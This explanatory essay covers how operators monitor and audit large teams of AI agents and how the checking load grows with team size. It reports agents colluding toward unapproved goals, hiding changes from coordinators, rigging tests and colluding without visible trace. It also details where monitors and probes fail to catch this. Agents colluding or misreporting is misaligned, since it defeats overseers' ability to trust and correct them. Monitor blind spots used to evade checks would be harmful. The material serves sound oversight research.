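# Audit budgets and monitor capacity as AI agent teams grow

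## The parts of a checking system for AI agent teams

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running programs or sending messages. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next step. An agent team is several AI agents that work at the same time and can affect one another through messages, shared files or shared tools. A busy team can do more in an hour than its operator could read in a day, so operators use a checking system. Software records what the agents do, other models search that record for trouble, and a few people decide how to respond to what the models find. Collusion attempts are the hardest thing to find. In a collusion attempt, two or more agents, called the coalition, coordinate towards a goal that their operators did not approve, as agents did in a July 2026 incident with about 1,200 OpenAI agents.

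Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the scale firms now deploy them. They also report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the tools agents use. Adding agents creates more work to check without giving each reviewer more hours to check it.

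Suppose a firm wants its booking website rebuilt. One agent, the coordinator, splits the job into tasks. One worker redesigns the database, a second writes the pages that customers see, and a third writes tests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this layout as a hub with spokes, in which the coordinator hands out sub-tasks, collects the results and fits them together. Real products are often looser. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's programming tool in which workers take the next free task from a shared list themselves and can message each other by name. The manual recommends three to five workers for most jobs, but some teams are larger. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes putting 16 agents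 on one shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler.

### One message, from log to decision

An item is one action or one message between agents that someone could check. If the database worker renames a field and messages the page worker to ask it to update its form to match, the renaming is one item and the message is another. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its actions, messages and, where available, its reasoning. The message therefore appears in both the sender's and the recipient's transcripts.

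A checking system first logs what the agents do. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp so that they could replay a session later. They read some of the logs by hand and used Cursor itself to find patterns in the rest. Anything left out of the log can't be checked later, which is an argument for logging everything. But Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents handle new clients, where keeping every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents becomes impractical, and the data sits with several companies that do not share it. They advise logging only part of the activity, at a sensible level of detail. This is risky when checking for collusion, because nobody knows beforehand which messages will matter.

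Next, a monitor reads the message. A monitor is a program, usually a language model, that scores how suspicious items or transcripts are. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals that a user would otherwise give. Anthropic says the classifier reviews each message between agents before delivery, and a message it blocks never arrives. The note about the renamed field fits the task, so it gets a low score and is delivered.

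A trusted monitor is a model that its operators believe will not collude with the agents it watches, often because it is weaker or was built separately. A weaker model may miss problems that a stronger one would catch. Building the monitor separately matters because a monitor from the same model family as the agents could plausibly share their blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

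Two rates describe a monitor's performance. The catch rate is the chance that a check recognises a bad item when it reads one, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of both. Among 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the classifier missed 17 percent, a catch rate of 83 percent. Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's own staff, it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the same classifier missed only 5.7 percent. A monitor's catch rate therefore depends on the kind of bad item, and a rate measured on data theft may not hold for collusion. Even a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent produces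 40 alerts for every 10,000 harmless items.

If the database worker instead asks the page worker to leave the renaming out of its report to the coordinator, the suspicion score goes up, though there may be an innocent reason. When the score passes the escalation threshold, the system hands the item to a stronger monitor or a human auditor. A human auditor is a person who reads what monitors pass on, or a sample of the record, and decides what to do. Some systems also escalate on a count. As Anthropic describes it, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the human after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

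The last part of the system is the response to an alert. The auditor may dismiss the alert, question the agents, undo the change or stop the work. Some of these responses can happen before a person reviews the alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who looks more closely and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Pausing an agent that works alone delays only that agent, but in a team it can also hold up every worker waiting for the agent's output, so false alarms are more disruptive there.

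### Checks before an action and checks afterwards

A monitor can read the database worker's message before delivery or find it in the log afterwards. Only a check before delivery can prevent harm such as a deleted database, but it makes the recipient wait and has to keep pace with the team. If the agents produce 10,000 items a day, spread evenly round the clock, a new one arrives every 8.6 seconds. If each check takes 30 seconds, four monitors have to work in parallel to match that average rate, and more are needed in a busy hour. A later check doesn't have to keep pace, so its queue can grow during the day and shrink at night. The monitor can also read only a sample, or wait until both workers have finished and read their transcripts together.

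Lin describes what a gate in front of every action does to a large team. The engineers had added a central quality-control agent that checked all finished work. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, and they removed it. They also required every code change to be entirely correct before it went in, but small errors then brought the whole system to a halt. They settled for a low, steady rate of errors, with a clean-up before release. This makes sense for typing mistakes, which another agent soon repairs. It is much less suitable for a collusion attempt, because the damage may be done before the clean-up and the agents doing the clean-up may belong to the coalition.

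Most designs therefore check some actions before they run and leave others for later review. In auto mode, Anthropic lets agents read files and edit those inside the project without a call to the classifier, because people can review the edits later through version control (software that keeps earlier states of every file). Operating system commands, web requests and launches of further agents go to the classifier first, unless a narrow rule already allows them. This reserves expensive real-time checks for actions that are hard to undo, but those checks can still add considerably to costs. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's live filters for model outputs, which at first added 23 percent to the computing bill. The company cut that to about 1 percent by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on what the light check flags.

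People are poor at reviewing actions when they must approve hundreds a day. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing at stake, so the exact figures call for some caution. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for any plan to have a person approve every action of a large agent team.

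Both kinds of check draw on the audit budget, which is the number of checks, tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter model use) or staff hours available for checking in a given period. Coverage is the share of all items that the system checks. A gate in front of every message covers 100 percent of messages, usually with quick and shallow checks. With the same budget, a system that checks afterwards can run fewer but deeper checks.

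### Records that look harmless one by one

Suppose the firm requires a second worker to review each change to the payment code, and the reviewer approves a change without opening the changed file. One transcript contains a request for review and the other a short approval, just as they would after an honest review. To notice that the reviewer never opened the file, an auditor has to compare both transcripts with the code.

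Reid and colleagues argue that a team of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Each agent has only part of the information, and the number of possible outcomes grows steeply once several agents interact, so an organisation has to analyse the whole system. Their report deals mainly with unreliable agents and largely sets deception aside, because it attributes most present risks to incompetence. It therefore supports the general claim about combinations of agents, but applying that claim to collusion is a modest inference.

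*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents built on the same model work on programming tasks and can do each other favours. Other teams' software depends on the same code, but those teams are absent, and after each task an agent receives only its own test results. The task can be done in a safe or a harmful way, and either satisfies the agent that asked for help. To decide whether a favour did harm, the experimenters undo only the changes that belong to it and check whether the absent teams' failing tests pass again. An auditor could not carry out this test by reading a single transcript, since the requester's record shows a finished task and the helper's shows an agent helping a colleague. The agents may not have intended any damage, which makes the auditor's work harder because collusion and misplaced helpfulness can leave similar records.

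Delegation can also hide unauthorised requests. In a worker's transcript, the coordinator's instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so whatever the coordinator asked for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent delegates work, while the system can still compare the assignment with what the human wanted. It runs the classifier again when the result comes back, over the worker's full history of actions. OpenAI had a related problem with a single agent over a long run, where every step could look acceptable although the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It responded with a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The equivalent for a team would be a monitor that compares several transcripts, and each comparison uses far more of the audit budget than checking one message.

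### A running example

The figures below are invented. They are round so that the arithmetic stays visible.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Agents in the team | 10 |
| Items per day | 10,000 |
| Thorough checks per day | 1,000 |
| Catch rate of a thorough check | 0.8 |
| Alerts that human auditors can read per day | 50 |
| Telling items left by one collusion attempt | 20 |

A thousand items per agent per day is a reasonable assumption. Lin reports 10 million tool calls in a week, in a project where most runs peaked at several hundred agents. If 500 agents were working throughout, that would be almost 3,000 calls per agent per day. Reviewing fifty alerts at ten minutes each takes slightly more than one person's working day. The catch rate of 0.8 is slightly below the 83 to 94 percent that Anthropic measured for its classifier on different sets of dangerous actions. But those figures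 are for single actions, and traces of coordination are probably harder to recognise, so 0.8 may well be too high for collusion.

A telling item is one that a thorough check could recognise as part of the attempt. The example assumes that all 20 telling items fall within one day, that each check reads one item, and that every telling item is equally easy to recognise. It also assumes that checks succeed or fail independently, and that a single recognised item exposes the attempt if an auditor reads the alert. These assumptions will not always hold in real cases. A monitor that misreads the first telling message may misread the next 19 for the same reason, and an attempt that shows only when someone compares transcripts might leave no telling items.

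With 1,000 checks for 10,000 items, coverage is 10 percent. The operator cares about the detection probability, the chance that at least one check exposes a given collusion attempt. This differs from the catch rate, which concerns only items that a monitor reads. Even an excellent monitor will miss the attempt if it never reads an item that would reveal the collusion.

The team now grows to 100 agents, but the budget stays at 1,000 thorough checks a day and the auditors still read 50 alerts. A coalition of the same size still leaves 20 revealing items, now among many more harmless ones. How does the detection probability change?

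## How the amount to check grows with team size

A team of 100 agents may produce more than ten times as much to check as a team of ten. The number of actions grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, n, but the number of messages can grow much faster, depending on who may write to whom. In a larger team, a monitor may also have to read more background to understand a single message, and the number of possible coalitions grows too fast for any budget to cover them all.

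### Actions

Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of actions if each new agent brings its own work, but may hardly increase it if the agents split a fixed job. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that the number of file writes barely changed as teams of coding agents grew from two agents to eight.

Poorly coordinated agents add to the number of actions to check, because they redo and repair each other's work. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares two versions of Cursor's software for running large teams of agents. Both versions used the same model to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its manual. The old version made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) in about two hours, which would have given an auditor roughly 70 times as many to read per hour as the new version. Much of that was probably busywork. The old version also ran into more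 than 70,000 conflicts between changes before the engineers paused it, while the new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours. It is reasonable to assume that actions grow in proportion to team size only when the team is well organised.

### Messages

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes a team's structure as a graph, where an arrow from agent A to agent B means that B can see A's output. The graph determines the number of channels if a two-way link counts as one channel.

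In a team with one coordinator, each of the other n − 1 agents has a single channel to it, so there are n − 1 channels. In a tree, the top agent directs several sub-coordinators, and each of them directs its own workers. A tree also has n − 1 channels, because every agent except the top one has exactly one superior, but the busiest agent handles fewer of them. With up to ten subordinates per agent, 100 agents fit into three levels, and the top agent has ten channels instead of 99. However, a message between workers in different branches takes four steps instead of two, and each step adds an item to the log, possibly with different wording.

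In an all-to-all team, each of the n agents can write to n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 channels. That is 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for 100.

Agents often leave most of the channels available to them unused. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent could message every other running agent, but workers sent each other less than one message per task, even when their instructions told them to collaborate. In one set-up, 84 percent of all messages went from a worker to the lead agent, a pattern close to that of a team with a coordinator. *COOP²* (2026) reports that messages grew about linearly with team size when the structure was fixed in advance. With a coordinator or a chain, six agents exchanged nearly twice as many messages as three in most settings.

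Message counts can also understate how much text there is to read. With minimal guidance, the coding teams sent seven to nine messages per task whichever model they used, but the strongest model wrote 3.4 times as much text as the weakest.

### Shared boards and shared files

Many teams use a shared board, where an agent posts a note once and all the others can read it. If each of n agents posts one note and all the others read it, there are n notes and n(n − 1) readings, or 90 readings for ten agents and 9,900 for 100.

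Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a variant in which agents take turns, each reading the whole group chat and adding a summary of its own work. The second agent reads one summary, the third reads two, and so on, which adds up to n(n − 1)/2 readings if every agent works once. Yet the measured cost grew only about linearly from one agent to seven. This is compatible with the faster growth in reading, because seven agents make just 21 readings of short summaries. Suppose each agent uses 50,000 tokens for its own work and writes a 300-token summary. Seven agents then use 350,000 tokens for work and 6,300 for reading summaries. A thousand agents would use 50 million for work and about 150 million for reading, so tests on small teams can easily miss the token use that dominates in large ones.

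A monitor needs to read each posting only once, so its basic load on a board grows linearly. The quadratic part appears after an alert, when an auditor must find out which of the 99 readers acted on a suspicious note. Developers can reduce this work by restricting who reads what. *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (2026) describes a debate among 100 agents in which each report went to fewer recipients. Repeated reading fell substantially, while the agents wrote about as much new discussion as before. Cursor's engineers instead set a maximum number of lines, according to Lin, for the shared guide that their agents maintain and every new agent reads at the start.

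Shared files also connect agents, even when the agents exchange no messages. In the old version of Cursor's software, 1,173 agents touched the same file. That file linked almost 690,000 pairs of agents, although the team's official structure was a tree. An operator who counts only message channels will underestimate how many ways agents can coordinate.

### Possible coalitions

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ possible subsets, since each agent is either in a given subset or outside it. Excluding the empty set and the n single-agent sets leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions. This number grows too quickly for an auditor to compare every possible group, but the auditor does not have to, because the evidence is in the items that agents leave behind.

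| Quantity | Formula | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, coordinator with workers | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Channels, tree | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Channels, all-to-all | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Postings on a board, one per agent | n | 10 | 100 |
| Readings of those postings | n(n − 1) | 90 | 9,900 |
| Possible coalitions of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 120 | 161,700 |
| Possible coalitions of any size | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 1,013 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

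### An exponent measured on small teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) fitted a single growth curve to measurements from 260 configurations, each combining a model, a team structure and a set of tasks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks ranged from web research and financial analysis to programming and planning in the game Minecraft. For a fair comparison, they gave every configuration about the same total number of reasoning tokens. They then counted turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response.

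| Structure | Mean turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised, all-to-all debate | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised, coordinator with workers | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid, coordinator plus messages between workers | 44.3 | 515% |

The fitted formula is T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where T is the number of turns and n is the number of agents. The exponent of 1.724 means that growth is closer to quadratic (an exponent of 2) than to linear (an exponent of 1). The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents and about 7,700 for 100, a 49-fold increase, so each agent in the larger team takes about five times as many turns on average.

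It would be unsafe to rely on this formula for a team of 100, because it was fitted to teams of at most four agents. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of up to nine, but that test compared how well the teams performed. The effects of size and structure are also hard to separate, because each structure appears in the data at only one size. At three agents the formula gives about 24 turns, whereas independent teams of three averaged 11.4 and decentralised ones 26.1. Some of the apparent effect of adding agents therefore comes from changing how they work together. The reported 95 percent interval for the exponent, 1.685 to 1.763, is narrow but does not account for this problem.

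The experimental settings also affected the counts. Decentralised teams had three agents, three rounds of debate and at most three steps per agent in each round. These settings allowed up to 27 steps, close to the measured average of 26.1 turns, so a different limit would probably have produced a different exponent.

A turn is also not the same as an item. Kim and colleagues report how many messages the agents sent per turn. Multiplying this by the number of turns gives about 11 messages per task for decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams alike. The hybrid teams took 60 percent more turns than the centralised ones without sending more messages.

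### Measurements on larger teams

Measurements from 2026 agree with the steep curve for small teams but not for larger ones. In *When Agents Coordinate*, messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 71.3 with eight. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of about 1.77, close to the exponent for turns. Growth on another task was also steep but varied between sessions. By sixteen agents the growth had stopped, because the agents had changed how they addressed each other. In the runs with up to sixteen agents, messages to one named colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run as teams grew beyond eight, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

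The total number of messages hardly changed as the team grew from eight agents to sixteen, but each broadcast reached fifteen other agents instead of seven. If everyone reads every broadcast, the number of readings rises from about 120 to about 520 per run. A monitor that scores each message once has about the same amount of work as before, but an auditor who wants to know what each agent had been told has over four times as much to trace.

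The agents' limits help explain why direct messages level off. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of coordination tests with two to 100 agents, assumes that an agent can follow every other agent in a team of ten. At 20 this becomes difficult, and at 50 or more the agents practically need a hierarchy or need to be strict about whom they listen to.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest team with published figures, a group of around 10,000 agents running at once. The group reached a solution to the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 each and three an hour, and fewer if the total includes messages from other groups that tried the same problem. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so there was one message for every 18 or 19 pairs,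 far fewer than if every agent had messaged every other. The count doesn't show how many agents read each message, so the number of readings could still have grown much faster.

Messages appear to be a small part of what there is to read, since the same figures put the agents' output at about 130 billion tokens, or 48,000 per message. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, but doesn't say how much the monitoring cost or how much of the output the monitors read.

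### How large teams have become

Ten thousand agents is exceptional even at OpenAI, where nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. Lin describes hundreds of agents working at once at Cursor, in a tree of planners and workers. The July 2026 incident involved about 1,200 agents. These teams are far larger than the three to five workers that Anthropic's manual recommends for ordinary jobs. Cursor's earlier system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and its new one peaks at about 1,000 a second. A reviewer who reads one commit a minute would need more than 16 hours to read one second of that peak output.

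Operators may not need teams this large. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he has no evidence that the fluid problem required 10,000 agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run the expensive comparison. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with up to 100 agents, most of the improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. Teams of 100 did much better than smaller ones within two hours, but teams of ten or 30 caught up when they had more time. Gains also flattened for the materials-design agents, whose average number of promising new structures rose from 3.33 with ten agents to 8.00 with 100, but only to 8.33 with 200.

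Diminishing returns from adding agents increase the amount of checking needed per unit of useful work. Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, for teams built on one OpenAI model. If the speed of useful work grows as n^λ, where n is the number of agents, he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times the agents would then get work done only three to five times as fast. If they also take ten times as many actions, an auditor has two to three times as many actions to check for each unit of useful work. A firm that sets its audit budget in proportion to the team's output will then be able to check a smaller share of the team's actions as the team grows.

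### Monitoring as a share of compute

An optimistic view is that monitoring can grow with the team, because monitors are programs too. An operator can reserve a fixed share of compute for them, say five percent of what the agents use, so that when the team grows tenfold, monitoring does too. On this view, only human hours stay fixed, since a firm can start 90 more agents in a minute but cannot hire and train auditors that quickly.

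Prices give this argument some support. Lin reports that review at Cursor is "much cheaper than the work it audits", but gives no percentage. Anthropic's live output filters eventually added only about one percent to the computing bill, though they look for harmful content rather than collusion. Model prices also vary widely. In the SQLite experiment, the workers cost $9,373 on GPT-5.5 and $411 on Cursor's Composer 2.5. If a cheap model monitors expensive agents, five percent of the money can pay for a lot of monitoring.

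The advantage disappears when the agents are cheap. Five percent of $411 is about $20, which pays for little reading by a frontier model. In the run with cheap workers, a frontier model that only did planning produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the cost. A fixed share therefore favours weak monitors when many inexpensive agents work at once.

A more serious difficulty is the amount of context each check requires. A fixed share keeps up with a growing team only if checking one item takes the same number of tokens in a large team as in a small one. Suppose an item is 500 tokens long and the monitor reads it together with the same agent's previous 19 items. Each check then takes 10,000 tokens whatever the size of the team, and the optimistic argument holds.

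But a monitor that looks for coordination may need a record of what the other agents were doing. Suppose it reads everything the team produced in the previous 15 minutes before it scores an item. At 10,000 items a day, ten agents produce about 104 items in that time, or 52,000 tokens of background. At 100,000 items a day, a hundred agents produce about 1,040 items, or 520,000 tokens. There are ten times as many checks and each needs ten times as much background, so the total amount of background to read grows a hundredfold while the agents' own compute grows tenfold. If monitoring a team of ten used five percent as much compute as the agents themselves, it would use 50 percent as much for 100 agents and 500 percent as much for 1,000.

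The operator can avoid much of this by having the monitor read each 15-minute stretch once and score all its items together. The amount of reading then grows linearly again, but once a stretch is too long for a model to read at one time, the operator has to divide the team among several monitors. Suppose ten monitors each watch ten of the 100 agents. Together they see only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, so if a monitor has to see both sides to detect a coalition, two randomly chosen agents would escape about nine times out of ten. Grouping agents that work closely together should help, though a coalition need not follow the official division of labour. Having monitors compare every group with every other would cover the remaining pairs, but the total reading would again grow quadratically.

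Summaries are another way to keep the background short. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) tests this on the agents themselves, giving each one detailed information about its neighbours and a single compressed description of all the agents further away. As the team grew from eight agents to 32, each agent's communication stayed at about 34,000 to 37,000 tokens per step. When agents exchanged their full states instead, it rose from 41,000 to 72,000. A monitor could also use summaries, at the risk of missing important details. For example, a summary of the team's progress would probably not mention that two workers agreed to leave something out of a report.

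Even with unlimited machine monitoring, auditors could read only so many alarms. At Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, checking all 100,000 items from a 100-agent team would produce about 400 false alarms a day, eight times as many as the auditors in the running example can read.

### The running example at 100 agents

Under linear growth, 100 agents produce 100,000 items a day. Applying the exponent of 1.724 to items instead of turns gives about 530,000, or 490,000 with the small correction in the formula. Given the evidence from larger teams, the linear figure is the better guess for a well-organised team with a coordinator or a tree structure. The higher figure is a useful pessimistic case, and Cursor's old software shows that poor organisation alone can multiply the number of actions by even more.

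| | 10 agents | 100 agents, linear growth | 100 agents, exponent 1.724 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 530,000 |
| Items per agent per day | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 5,300 |
| Coverage with 1,000 thorough checks | 10% | 1% | about 0.19% |
| Checks needed for 10% coverage | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 53,000 |

If the operator increases the machine budget in proportion to the number of agents, it can run 10,000 thorough checks a day. Coverage then returns to 10 percent under linear growth, but is only about 1.9 percent in the pessimistic case.

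## What a collusion attempt leaves in the record

In the running example, a collusion attempt leaves 20 telling items, and a thorough check could recognise each one on its own. Real attempts can leave weaker evidence. A coalition may write its plan into one message, spread it over several messages that each look harmless, or leave only an odd pattern in its members' behaviour.

### Messages, combinations and patterns

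The easiest evidence to use is a message that reveals the plan. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents divided software tasks among themselves. One agent told a partner on a private channel that taking a certain task "maximizes our coalition value". A monitor needs almost no context to recognize this message as a collusion attempt.

Other messages are evidence of collusion only when read together. Suppose the database worker on the booking website posts a note that the old sample data no longer match live bookings. Later the page worker asks the test worker to run the payment tests on the old sample data, and the test worker reports to the coordinator that all payment tests pass. Each message is ordinary on its own, but together they suggest that two workers arranged a test that could not fail. A monitor has to see all three messages to notice this, and a random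 sample of single messages will rarely include them all.

Sometimes no message in the record reveals the collusion. Two workers might approve each other's changes within a minute and take 20 minutes over everyone else's. An auditor can notice this only by comparing many approvals, and needs to know how long honest reviews take. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation, such as the two knowing each other's code well.

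Agents vary widely in how often they put their coordination into words. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined one environment where agents colluded without being told to. Only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes contained text that stated the coordination. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) analysed another research group's recordings of uninstructed collusion, in which the agents discussed it openly. A classifier that only counted words worked fairly well on those recordings. Operators can't know which situation they are in without studying their own agents.

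Patterns in behaviour also don't show whether the agents' communication caused the harm. Rose and colleagues first define collusion strictly, as agents communicating and taking harmful actions they would not have taken without the communication. They then drop the causal condition for practical use, because testing it means rerunning the episode with a message removed, which an auditor working from the log of a past run usually can't do.

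### Measuring collusion by the damage

*Colosseum* (February 2026, later revised) avoids part of this problem by using tasks in which every possible outcome has a known score. In the main task, six agents play engineers who divide up tickets (small jobs such as writing a feature or testing it). Every agent can see each ticket's priority and the skills and effort it requires, but only its own skills and free hours. The agents discuss who should do what, then each claims one ticket or none. The team gains points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when an agent lacks the skills or time for its ticket, and when two agents claim the same ticket.

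Formally, this is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a formula F gives the team's score for any complete set of choices x. If x* is the best set, the team's regret is F(x*) − F(x), the number of points it failed to earn. When nobody can compute the best set, the score of the same team working without collusion replaces F(x*).

Regret alone doesn't separate collusion from clumsiness, since an honest team also makes bad choices. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ask what a particular subset of agents contributed. They hold the choices of everyone outside the subset S at a baseline, insert the choices that S made, and call S Δ-collusive if

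F(x*) − F(choices of S, baseline choices of the others) ≥ Δ.

They also calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while all the others kept their choices. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. For example, if two members could each have earned one more point and four outsiders could each have earned four more, the coalition advantage is three, meaning the members came closer than the outsiders to the most they could have earned.

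To find out whether a private channel leads to collusion, the researchers ran the same tasks with and without one. They picked the two agents for the channel at random and described it neutrally, without suggesting collusion. A language model then read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5, so the researchers could compare what the agents discussed with what they did. In direct collusion, both the rating and the coalition advantage rise. In attempted collusion, the agents plan together but gain nothing. In hidden collusion, they gain an advantage although their conversation shows no sign of collusion.

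Of the six models in the first version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini colluded directly, two Kimi K2 models only attempted it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini showed hidden collusion. The Kimi agents had better tickets available when their turn came but did not take them, even when the coalition moved first.

The revision tested 19 models with ten pairs of runs each and found less dramatic results. Across models, the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. Private channels therefore reliably produced suspicious talk but did not reliably benefit the coalition. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones.

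Some models may still engage in hidden collusion. GPT-4.1-mini had shown signs of possible collusion in the larger test, so the researchers expanded its evaluation to 50 pairs of runs and found an average gain in coalition advantage of 2.18 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 4.30). They call this result exploratory because they chose the model after seeing its first results, and with 19 models to choose from, one could easily appear to collude by chance.

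The model's ratings of the conversations are also imperfect. Three people scored 36 transcripts for comparison. The model's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on whether agents had tried to tamper with decisions elsewhere (0.37) or planned to deceive others (0.42).

Reading private messages can still be very effective against collusion when agents write their plans down. In 40 pairs of runs, GPT-5.4-mini agents had instructions to collude. In one run of each pair, a monitor read the private channel and posted whatever it flagged on the public board. Average coalition advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it.

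An auditor in a real firm could not simply copy the method. The auditor could calculate coalition advantage only for a known list of suspects, and nobody has a formula that scores every possible way of building a booking website. *Colosseum* is more useful for testing models before deployment, and for showing that a monitor reading agents' conversations will flag many plans that produce no advantage and miss some advantages that the agents never discussed.

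### What probes detect

If neither messages nor outcomes are clear enough evidence of collusion, an operator might examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Mohsin and Rahman recorded activations at three middle layers when an agent reached the end of a public message. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression, which finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is its position along each layer's direction, averaged over the three layers. Probing requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model from a provider cannot do it.

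Published results for probes looked strong. Researchers usually report them as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on a card game with secret signals. The best probing method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the game. Language models reading the game's transcript had failed to detect the collusion unless they saw examples first.

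Mohsin and Rahman suspected that figures from earlier tests measured something other than collusion, because every colluder in those tests had been told to collude and no honest agent had. In their main experiment, committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a worse one. The colluders receive a private brief to push the worse option without being noticed and, if there are several, share a private channel. Of 1,000 attempts, 412 succeeded, meaning every colluder voted for the worse option. A second experiment uses boards that review code.

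The simplest of three pitfalls is that a monitor scoring an episode after the vote has access to the result. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the worse option reached an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion, but it can't detect anything before the vote. Language models reading the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it, and the pre-vote score is the one an operator needs to prevent the damage.

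The second pitfall is that a detector may respond to the brief rather than to collusion. The researchers added agents that received the same brief with a note that they had declined, and that then refused in the private channel. The published type of probe did not separate colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers, but only 19 percent of ordinary agents.

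A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples caught 86 percent of attempts before the vote, with a threshold that let 1 percent of non-colluding discussions raise an alarm. But its ability to tell colluders from refusers seemed to depend partly on the brief and the private messages. When the researchers removed both from the input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC for colluders against refusers dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. In the code-review experiment and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on inputs without the brief. That objection does not apply to another result, in which the probe flagged 59 percent of the episodes where colluders held the brief but never acted on it.

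The third pitfall affects comparisons with monitors that read text. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. The researchers built a classifier that used the option every agent had supported in each round, and it caught 5 percent of attempts at the same false alarm rate. This can be a ceiling only for monitors that rely on the agents' positions, though the researchers treat it as a ceiling for any monitor that reads the public record. Their own text classifiers caught 18 to 20 percent and the best language model caught 25 percent, so the wording must contain some further evidence. All of these rates are far below the probe's 86 percent, mainly because the probe had indirect access to a brief that the text monitors were not given.

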